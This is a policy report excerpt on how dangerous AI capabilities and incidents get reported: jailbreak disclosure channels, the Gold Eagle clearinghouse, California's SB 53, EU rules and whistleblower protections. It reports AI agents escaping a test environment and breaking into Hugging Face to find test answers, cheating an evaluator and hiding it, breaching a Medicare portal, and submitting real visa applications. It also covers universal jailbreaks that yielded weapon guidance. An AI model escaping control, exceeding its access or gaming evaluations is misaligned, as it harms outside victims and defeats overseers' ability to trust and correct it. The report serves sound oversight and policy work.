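5. Hostile actors lack access to the capability in the meantime.

According to the researchers, defenders gain time if adversaries either do not know about a capability or cannot get a model that has it. The scheme can therefore still work if a rival learns about a well-guarded internal model, because defenders still have time to prepare. Secrecy matters most when the model is already on sale and adversaries have not noticed what it can do.

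The first premise is most plausible for unreleased models, which few people outside the company can examine. The company may still miss the capability, since new abilities can appear unexpectedly and tests are imperfect. After release, finders have less of an advantage over adversaries. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe research in which one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four frontier models. The jailbreaks combined simple, publicly available techniques, so an adversary could have found them too. They also cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, trains its members in jailbreaking.

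It is more doubtful that finders will report, because companies fear that a report will leak trade secrets or damage their reputation. The researchers answer that reports would omit training methods, that an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets, and that contracts could limit what agencies do with the information. These measures should protect a company's methods fairly well, but they do less for its reputation, because news that its model can attack power stations would be damaging even without technical detail.

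Antitrust law is mainly a problem when companies share information with each other, since competitors who discuss unreleased products may appear to be colluding. In 2014, American antitrust authorities said that sharing information on cyber threats would not normally raise this concern. The researchers wanted similar guidance for AI but conceded that information about capabilities is more commercially sensitive. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggested a limited exemption for safety information, through legislation or a letter from the Federal Trade Commission.

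Liability gives companies another reason to keep quiet, because a written record of a danger could help victims prove negligence. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, add that a duty to disclose test results may discourage rigorous testing. They propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability arising from their reports. Lawmakers would have to draft it narrowly, because if it also covered the decision to release the model, a company could report a danger, release the model anyway and escape liability for any resulting harm.

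Outside testers run legal risks of their own. Looking for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use, and Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes a call for safe harbours to protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans. If a model works out classified information about nuclear weapons, the person who prompted it might be breaking the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act, although it is uncertain how courts would apply those laws to AI. Company employees and contractors may also have signed non-disclosure agreements, and they need whistleblower protection.

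### Judgement, secrecy and access

If finders do report, the coordinator may receive too many reports to handle. The researchers cite as a warning CyberTipline, the American hotline for child-abuse material, which has struggled to manage the reports it receives. They propose giving trusted finders an electronic signature that moves their reports up the queue, using a standard form, and making clear that the channel is only for a small set of severe risks.

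These measures would probably work while most reports come from a few large companies. They could disadvantage independent researchers, who are likely to send more reports of lower average quality. An important discovery by an unknown researcher would start with the lowest priority. A contractor and a developer may also disagree about how serious a finding is, and the researchers who studied this problem found no clear way to settle such disputes.

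Capture is harder to prevent than overload. The coordinator would depend on a handful of companies for most of its information and much of its technical understanding, so it might hesitate to offend them. The researchers wanted the coordinator to have funding and staffing that keep it independent, and government evaluators who can check what companies report. The checking seems more important, because even an impartial official has to trust a model's developer if no one in government can test the model.

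A government agency that carries out cyberattacks may want to use a reported capability before other countries learn to defend against it. The United States has long faced a similar choice between exploiting software flaws and disclosing them, and officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which ones to disclose. A coordinator for AI would need a similar procedure, or companies with foreign customers could reasonably hesitate to report.

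The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. The researchers' tentative biological working group has a lead department and 11 other bodies, and five more offices would join every working group. They suggest sending each report to a whole group at once, which is quick but shares it widely. To limit this risk, they would collect as little information as possible, label it by sensitivity and withhold some details from the working groups. Government systems are still attractive targets. Bracken (2026) reported in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that regulators had faced questions in Congress after a breach of a US Treasury system. The Treasury also helps run the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, though this does not mean the intruders reached it.

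The last premise is largely outside the coordinator's control. Adversaries can steal a model's weights, recruit an employee with access or train a similar model themselves. If the developer has published the weights, adversaries can download them. This makes it harder to deal with the researchers' other scenario, which involves an open-source biology tool.

### Three other designs

Kolt and colleagues proposed a wider exchange in which developers also inform each other. Developers would tell governments how they build and deploy their models. They would share information on risks, incidents (including near misses) and safeguards with governments, other developers and selected independent experts. Only developers that contribute would receive reports from others, which would give them a reason to join.

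Their plan would spread useful warnings faster than a channel that passes through one office. A company that learned of a rival's test results could check its own models the same day. But the plan would also send evidence of dangerous capabilities to competitors. The boundary between shared and restricted information is also unclear, because a single test could easily belong in both categories. In their biological examples, an evaluation of a model's skill at designing experiments goes only to governments, while the results of tests for biological risk go to everyone in the scheme.

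Kolt and colleagues recognise this overlap and would let developers send the most dangerous findings to only some government bodies. To protect reputations, they would remove the developer's name from some reports, though they admit that readers may guess it from the tests. Readers often would, because there are so few frontier developers. Companies could also pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith.

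An information-sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is usually a private body through which companies in one industry exchange security warnings. In 2024, a bipartisan group of US senators suggested exploring one for AI. The disclosure researchers worried that a centre covering all "AI risks" would receive an enormous number of reports and react too slowly to the worst ones. Kraprayoon and colleagues thought such centres were better suited to sharing information about attackers and about weaknesses in AI systems themselves.

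The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, has gone furthest in practice. In 2024 it was unclear whether its members would share evaluation results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Forum has since brokered an information-sharing agreement among members that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They want the companies to use it heavily for data on jailbreaks and to publish how much they use it, which outsiders cannot otherwise see.

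| Design | Who would learn of a dangerous capability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government coordinator | The coordinator, then selected defenders | Depends on one office's judgement |
| Kolt and colleagues' scheme | Governments, participating developers and selected experts | Many recipients, some of them competitors |
| ISAC for AI | Member companies, and government through the centre | Very broad scope |
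| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Leaves out non-members and does not by itself inform defenders elsewhere |

The Forum could complement a government coordinator, since its members can quickly fix a weakness that their models share. It is a poor substitute for one, because AI companies cannot patch a water utility's computers or change how DNA orders are screened.

### The American channels of 2026

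President Trump's order of June 2026 created parts of the system the researchers had wanted, but it dealt with software flaws separately from the models that find them. One section required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving and prioritising reports from several industries.

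Gold Eagle collects flaws that AI models have found, confirms them and removes duplicates. It then discloses them to vendors through VINCE, the Software Engineering Institute's online platform, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

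*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said that the government had exaggerated what Gold Eagle could do, but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be valuable because AI can find flaws faster than people can fix them. In August, CISA's acting director called for "ruthless prioritization".

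GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* points out that much depends on whether companies trust the system enough to share their findings. Their main legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers liability, antitrust and confidentiality. Congress had authorised it only until 30 September 2026, less than three months after the launch. Wiley advised companies to consider contractual protections as well, in case the law lapsed or did not fully cover Gold Eagle.

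Gold Eagle is not designed to receive reports about what a model can do. If one company suddenly reported many serious flaws, that might suggest it had a powerful new model, but the government could only infer this. A different section of the White House order covers capabilities, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) confirms that the two processes are separate. Under the order, the developer of a "covered frontier model" can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

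This arrangement resembles the first half of the cyber scenario, in which a company warns the government before release. However, it is voluntary, covers only cyber ability, and gives independent researchers no way to submit a finding.

### Channels for independent researchers

Independent researchers mostly have to report to the companies whose models they test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both done so, say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both companies pay for jailbreaks that produce information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply to join these programmes and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing their findings, "even resolved ones", elsewhere without its consent. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several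 companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the others.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary vulnerability programmes. Google has argued that jailbreaks need long-term work, and it directs users to the feedback buttons in its products, which give a researcher no place to explain a technique. SpaceXAI offers an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

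One failed report does not show how a company treats every report, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and has an interest in better disclosure channels. But he says companies dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings and set their own timetables for repairs, even though it has personal contacts.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, share it with other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The company doesn't pay for findings. Anthropic set it up after an alleged cyber jailbreak reportedly led the US government to suspend access to the model within days of its launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the programmes to this outside pressure.

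The type of harm may also explain part of it. Many software exploits lose their value after a patch, whereas instructions for a chemical weapon remain dangerous after the company has blocked the jailbreak that produced them. This is a good reason to keep the harmful answers secret permanently, but not to prevent a researcher from warning other developers or a government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that make roughly this distinction.

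*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, found similar confusion. It compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Many AI researchers did not know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC or CISA. Reporters wanted short forms, while recipients wanted details such as the model's exact version and how the reporter had accessed it.

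The same team built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that produces one standard report for several recipients. It puts into practice the common report form that Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) set out for flaws that affect more than one model. A reporter answers six required questions, sees further ones only if they are relevant, and then chooses who should receive the report. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, who announced the tool in July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimated that reporting a flaw separately to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. When they announced it, the tool was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

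CERT/CC is one of the tool's recipients. Its experts review the reports that arrive through VINCE and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. At least for flaws, CERT/CC is close to the non-governmental coordinator that the 2024 researchers considered as a fallback. The tool also accepts reports of hazards, so a researcher could use it to report a dangerous capability. But it preselects recipients based on what the report describes, and these can include incident databases that publish what they receive, so someone with evidence about a weapon would need to check the list carefully.

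Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further by creating an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would verify reporters' identities, grade each jailbreak by a published standard, and alert all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, reporters could publish their work and collect a reward. The AI companies would pay for the rewards, which could make the clearinghouse reluctant to embarrass them. Its founders would have to protect its grading from that pressure. The clearinghouse would publish how severe the jailbreaks were and how long each company took to fix them, which would help outsiders notice if the founders failed.

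## Legal duties to report, and protection for staff who speak up

Companies can decline to use voluntary channels, so several American states and the European Union have made some reporting compulsory. Their laws combine three duties. A duty to report capabilities requires a developer to tell the government what a model can do, for example by handing over test results. A duty to report incidents applies after something has gone wrong, such as the theft of model weights. A duty to publish requires the developer to explain publicly how it manages risk.

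These duties differ greatly in how early a warning they give. Suppose all three had applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used for six weeks before the company announced it. Under a capability duty, officials could have had the hacking results within days or weeks. An incident duty would have produced no report, because no accident had happened. A publication duty would have produced a document only after the six weeks. Most current laws rely on incident reports and publication.

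### The federal duty of 2023

Executive Order 14110 came closest to a full duty to report capabilities. It required the Commerce Department to collect information from every company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or intended to. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, the results had to cover subjects listed in the order, including whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop biological weapons and whether it could find software flaws and write exploits for them. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

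Officials could therefore learn of a dangerous ability before release, and of a training run before it finished. The order's weakness was its legal basis, the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president steer industry towards the needs of national defence. The Act also lets the government demand information from companies, and BIS, the export-control bureau that received the reports, uses this power to survey military suppliers.

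Defenders of the reporting duty could point out that the Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Critics answered that a power to study whether industry can supply the armed forces does not cover permanent supervision of a commercial technology. This was a stronger objection to a standing duty than it would have been to a single survey. It became stronger still in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

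In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before BIS had finalised the rule or any court had ruled on the legal question. Companies had been reporting for about a year by then. A duty that Congress had written into law would have survived the change of president.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the technical knowledge. Government bodies then check what the companies say. The law is also meant to produce evidence about AI risks that lawmakers can use later.

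The law applies to any "frontier developer" that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and have more duties. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026 were xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. The law does not cover specialised biological tools because they are not general-purpose models.

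Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, when they consider a risk too high, and how they protect unreleased weights. They must also summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety if published. The law sets no minimum standard for any of this, according to *SB 53* (2025), the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

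Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is therefore slightly too harsh in claiming that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions" and no verified compliance. But a company can lower its legal risk by promising little, and no independent auditor has to check whether it keeps its promises. An earlier version of the bill would have required such audits from 2030.

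Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which usually deals with wildfires and earthquakes. A developer has 15 days to report after it discovers a "critical safety incident". If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports to the office. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

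- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

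A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage above $1 billion, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

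The last condition excludes much of what defenders fear from a model like Mythos Preview. LawAI reads the definition as excluding any cyberattack that a human directs, however large. A court might still include an attack in which a criminal gives an AI agent a target and then leaves it alone, but the definition is better suited to software that escapes human control than to a capable tool used by criminals.

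The 24-hour rule also applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. A company that finds in testing that its model can design a dangerous virus has found a capability rather than an incident, so neither deadline starts. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that timely incident reporting lets the government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge", but its operative clauses mostly require reports only after someone has been hurt.

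SB 53 has one provision that resembles a duty to report capabilities. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. They can reveal something about an unreleased model, but they concern risks from the company's own use, such as a model evading oversight. A developer could therefore submit a reassuring summary for a hacking model that is safe with its own engineers but would be dangerous with criminals.

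### Who can read the reports

Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. Only staff with a specific need for the internal-use summaries may see them. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the governor and the legislature an annual report with anonymised, aggregate information about the incidents it has reviewed.

Secrecy makes it easier for companies to be candid and keeps hazardous information from attackers, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the state's reading of the evidence until the annual report appears, if then. Anonymity may not work well because there are so few developers. A reader who learns that one incident involved a swarm of agents and a code-hosting site will know which company it was. The office may respond by removing so much detail that other developers can learn little from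 what remains.

The state also has limited means to act on what it learns. LawAI notes that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) similarly argues that any federal version should include emergency powers.

The California Legislature authorised the office to designate federal reporting rules that developers could follow instead of the state's. The federal rules must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's, but they don't have to require a report to California.

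### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers much less time to report an incident than California's law does.

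The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model qualifies once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. A voluntary code of practice explains the Act's requirements in more detail. Developers that sign it give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time they release it.

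| | Information about risk | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| California | Public framework and model reports; confidential summaries on internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| New York | Public framework | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Public framework | Incident reports required |
| EU | Notice of models above the threshold; confidential model reports under the code | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

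The European system comes closer to a duty to report capabilities than the American state laws do, because the model report includes test results and goes to a regulator. But the report arrives around the time of release, so it would have given European officials little warning of Mythos Preview. The EU also counts more events as serious incidents. Serious harm to property or the environment can qualify even if the damage is under a billion dollars, and the code names cyberattacks explicitly.

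### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI agents that had escaped from an isolated test environment broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. According to California's lawsuit, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The agents reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

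Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California officials, the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Such a serious event could fall outside the law because of how the law defines a critical safety incident.

| Kind of critical safety incident | How the intrusion compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights that causes death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
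| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The damage was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| Deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The closest fit, but open to argument |

The deception clause is the only one that does not depend on harm. OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception would probably not have applied, because the company was testing their hacking ability. The event would then fall outside the clause only if the agents did not use deception to defeat OpenAI's controls, or if their behaviour did not show a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. The second is hard to accept for agents that could break into outside companies, but the law does not define how much of an increase is material, so a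 developer with lawyers will usually be able to argue that its own case falls short.

Legislators had narrowed the definition before the final vote. According to the Assembly committee, one change made to meet opponents' objections limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". Others raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and moved risk assessments of internal models from public disclosure to confidential summaries. Another change strengthened the bill by halving the number of deaths that defined a catastrophe, which had been more than 100 in a version analysed earlier by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But without the requirement that a loss of control cause injury, OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion within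 15 days of discovering it.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his original bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Its examples included a model acting on its own without a user's request, which fits what the agents did.

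OpenAI announced this event on 21 July, so the gap in the law did not keep it secret. The gap may have mattered more for the incidents the company did not announce. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. Investigators obtained the larger number only after opening an inquiry in September and serving a subpoena on the 30th. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI still refused to give details of the full set.

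The state sued on 16 November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published technical and independent reports on the intrusion. Unfair-competition penalties are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so a court order to change OpenAI's testing would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

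OpenAI notified European authorities about the intrusion. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that this guaranteed little, because EU rules do not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

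SB 53 would not have prevented this delay. An incident with minor effects does not count as a critical safety incident, and even if it had, the report would have gone to an office in California. The law does not require a developer to notify an organisation its model has broken into, or that organisation's government. Data-breach laws usually put the duty to notify on the hacked organisation, which must first detect the intrusion.

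A deadline that starts when the developer discovers the event can also allow long delays, because the developer may discover it late. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face informed it, days afterwards. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October. Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic knew, so a 15-day limit would have saved little time.

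Faster detection depends on what records developers keep and how closely they monitor their agents. GovAI therefore wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve and to require better ways of tracing an agent to the company that runs it. A victim such as the Medicare portal's operator could then find out whom to contact without waiting for the developer to notice.

### Arguments for narrow duties

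Business groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed SB 53 or asked for changes, while Anthropic supported it. The usual objections to broad reporting duties concern burden, noise and secrecy.

A useful incident report requires staff to reconstruct what an agent did, perhaps over thousands of steps, and find the cause. This could be a serious burden for a small company, but the duties in California's SB 53 fall on a handful of developers that can afford enormous training runs. OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face intrusion (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its support does not prove that a wider duty would be a light burden for every company, because a leading company may gain if tougher rules are harder for its smaller rivals to meet.

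A wide duty could also bury important reports under trivial ones. Agents make mistakes constantly, and a cautious company might report every failed command. As a rough estimate based on OpenAI's figure, if five developers each had 80 losses of control to report in a year, the state would receive 400 reports. The 2024 plan for a federal coordinator estimated that an office of 15 people could handle between 100 and 1,000. That makes 400 manageable, though the number could grow quickly as companies run more agents.

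Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident reports among the main choices California still has to make, along with how detailed frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover. Some contributors to their report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well, but some now have an interest in the outcome.

A harm threshold cuts the number of reports but is a poor filter for early warning, because whether somebody gets hurt depends partly on luck and on which computer an agent attacks. The skill needed to break into Hugging Face would have been the same if the target had been a hospital. A threshold based on what the model did, such as gaining access to an outside system, would exclude most trivial errors and still catch the events that reveal a dangerous ability.

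Secrecy is the hardest of the three objections to answer. The fear of liability that deters voluntary disclosure can also make required reports vague, because a candid report states what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, as Hoefer notes. Reports may also describe flaws in victims' systems that attackers could still use. GovAI proposes testing safe harbours for early and honest reporting. That seems better than a narrow duty, because companies can still write vaguely about the few incidents a narrow duty covers.

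### Proposals to widen the duties

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious ones. Developers would then have to plan fixes, regulators would check that they made them, and other companies would learn the lessons. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion whether or not anyone was hurt.

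Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws in September 2026, and his administration published its recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under these recommendations, the state could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

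The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Independent testing would add the most to early warning, since outside testers could report a capability before any incident. Requiring it would be politically difficult because legislators removed mandatory audits from SB 53 only a year earlier, though that was before agents had broken into anyone's systems.

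The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing the process. The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. The practices define a "super intelligence control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises its operator's controls. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company.

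The Hugging Face intrusion fits this definition, as does an episode that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. The federal practices also invite companies to share near misses, which can reveal a recurring weakness before it causes damage. However, companies can ignore the practices because they are voluntary, and the definition excludes actions that an attacker directs. A criminal's use of a model to break into a bank would not count as a control incident, although the task force's broader process is meant to cover hacks and jailbreaks.

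Three major proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department, provide for government evaluations and allow officials to block dangerous models. States could keep stricter laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | Distinctive feature |
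|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Contains no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators work inside AI companies |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address late discovery, because officials inside a company could learn of a new ability at about the same time as its staff. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would cover a case like Hugging Face. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time given that Chinese and open-weight models trail the American frontier by about eight months. The MONITOR Act would require a government decision before release but would not by itself reveal a model that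 a company keeps for internal use. All three proposals would rest on legislation, which avoids the weakness that left Executive Order 14110 open to challenge.

### Whistleblowers

Every reporting duty relies on the developer to admit that it applies. Employees can correct a false or missing report, and they may know about a dangerous capability long before the law requires their employer to report it. SB 53 protects them from retaliation in two ways, which LawAI describes in detail.

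California's general whistleblower law protects any employee of a frontier developer who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. SB 53 made this protection more useful by giving AI companies new legal duties. Breaches now include failing to report a critical safety incident, making a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, failing to follow their own frameworks.

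A smaller group, the "covered employees", may also report dangers even when no law has been broken. They are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To report, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

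Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. They must update the person who made the report every month and give the board a summary every quarter. This is sensible for concerns that managers have overlooked, but it will help less when the board already knows about the danger and has accepted it.

The protection has large gaps:

- **Contractors.** Legislators removed them from the bill, although AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.
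- **Outside evaluators.** Firms that test models for developers have no protection if they report a finding or help a government investigation. They may be the first to discover a dual-use capability, and they depend on the developer for future work.
- **Other employees.** An engineer who comes across a dangerous ability may not count as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the term could include most staff whose work concerns safety or information security, or only a small safety team.
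- **Smaller or different dangers.** A risk of 49 deaths is below the threshold. So is a risk of many deaths in separate incidents, and LawAI reads the law as excluding cyberattacks that humans direct.

The threshold is hard for an employee to apply. Someone who sees a model write a working exploit has to judge whether the model could contribute to more than 50 serious casualties or a billion dollars of damage in one incident, and whether a human would be supervising it. LawAI worries that employees who cannot be sure will stay silent. It contrasts the rule with New York's whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to a single person.

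Penalties are also weak. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, while a large frontier developer earns more than $500 million a year. An employee can also sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation, and California shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer, so the risk of a lawsuit probably deters companies more than the fine does. Employees need only act in good faith to submit a report through the internal channel, but they must have reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee who submits an honest but poorly supported report may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company breaks their anonymity.

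A contractor, like any member of the public, can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but gains no protection from retaliation. The EU's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Unlike California's law, the directive also covers contractors, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation. But it protects reports of legal breaches, so it may not cover a report about a dangerous capability that a company has handled lawfully.

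American staff can also report to the Securities and Exchange Commission if a company misleads investors about its risks. The commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, a much stronger incentive than SB 53 offers. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026, so its statements to investors will face closer scrutiny. This channel is useful when a company has hidden a danger, but not when it has described the danger accurately and decided to accept it, because then there is no misleading statement to report.

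## Testing by government institutes

A government that tests a model itself does not have to wait for the developer to report what the model can do. UK AISI and CAISI both test frontier models, often before release, but neither is a regulator. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a British minister's answer to a parliamentary question, described UK AISI's role as building evidence on AI's risks to inform government decisions.

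### How a capability evaluation works

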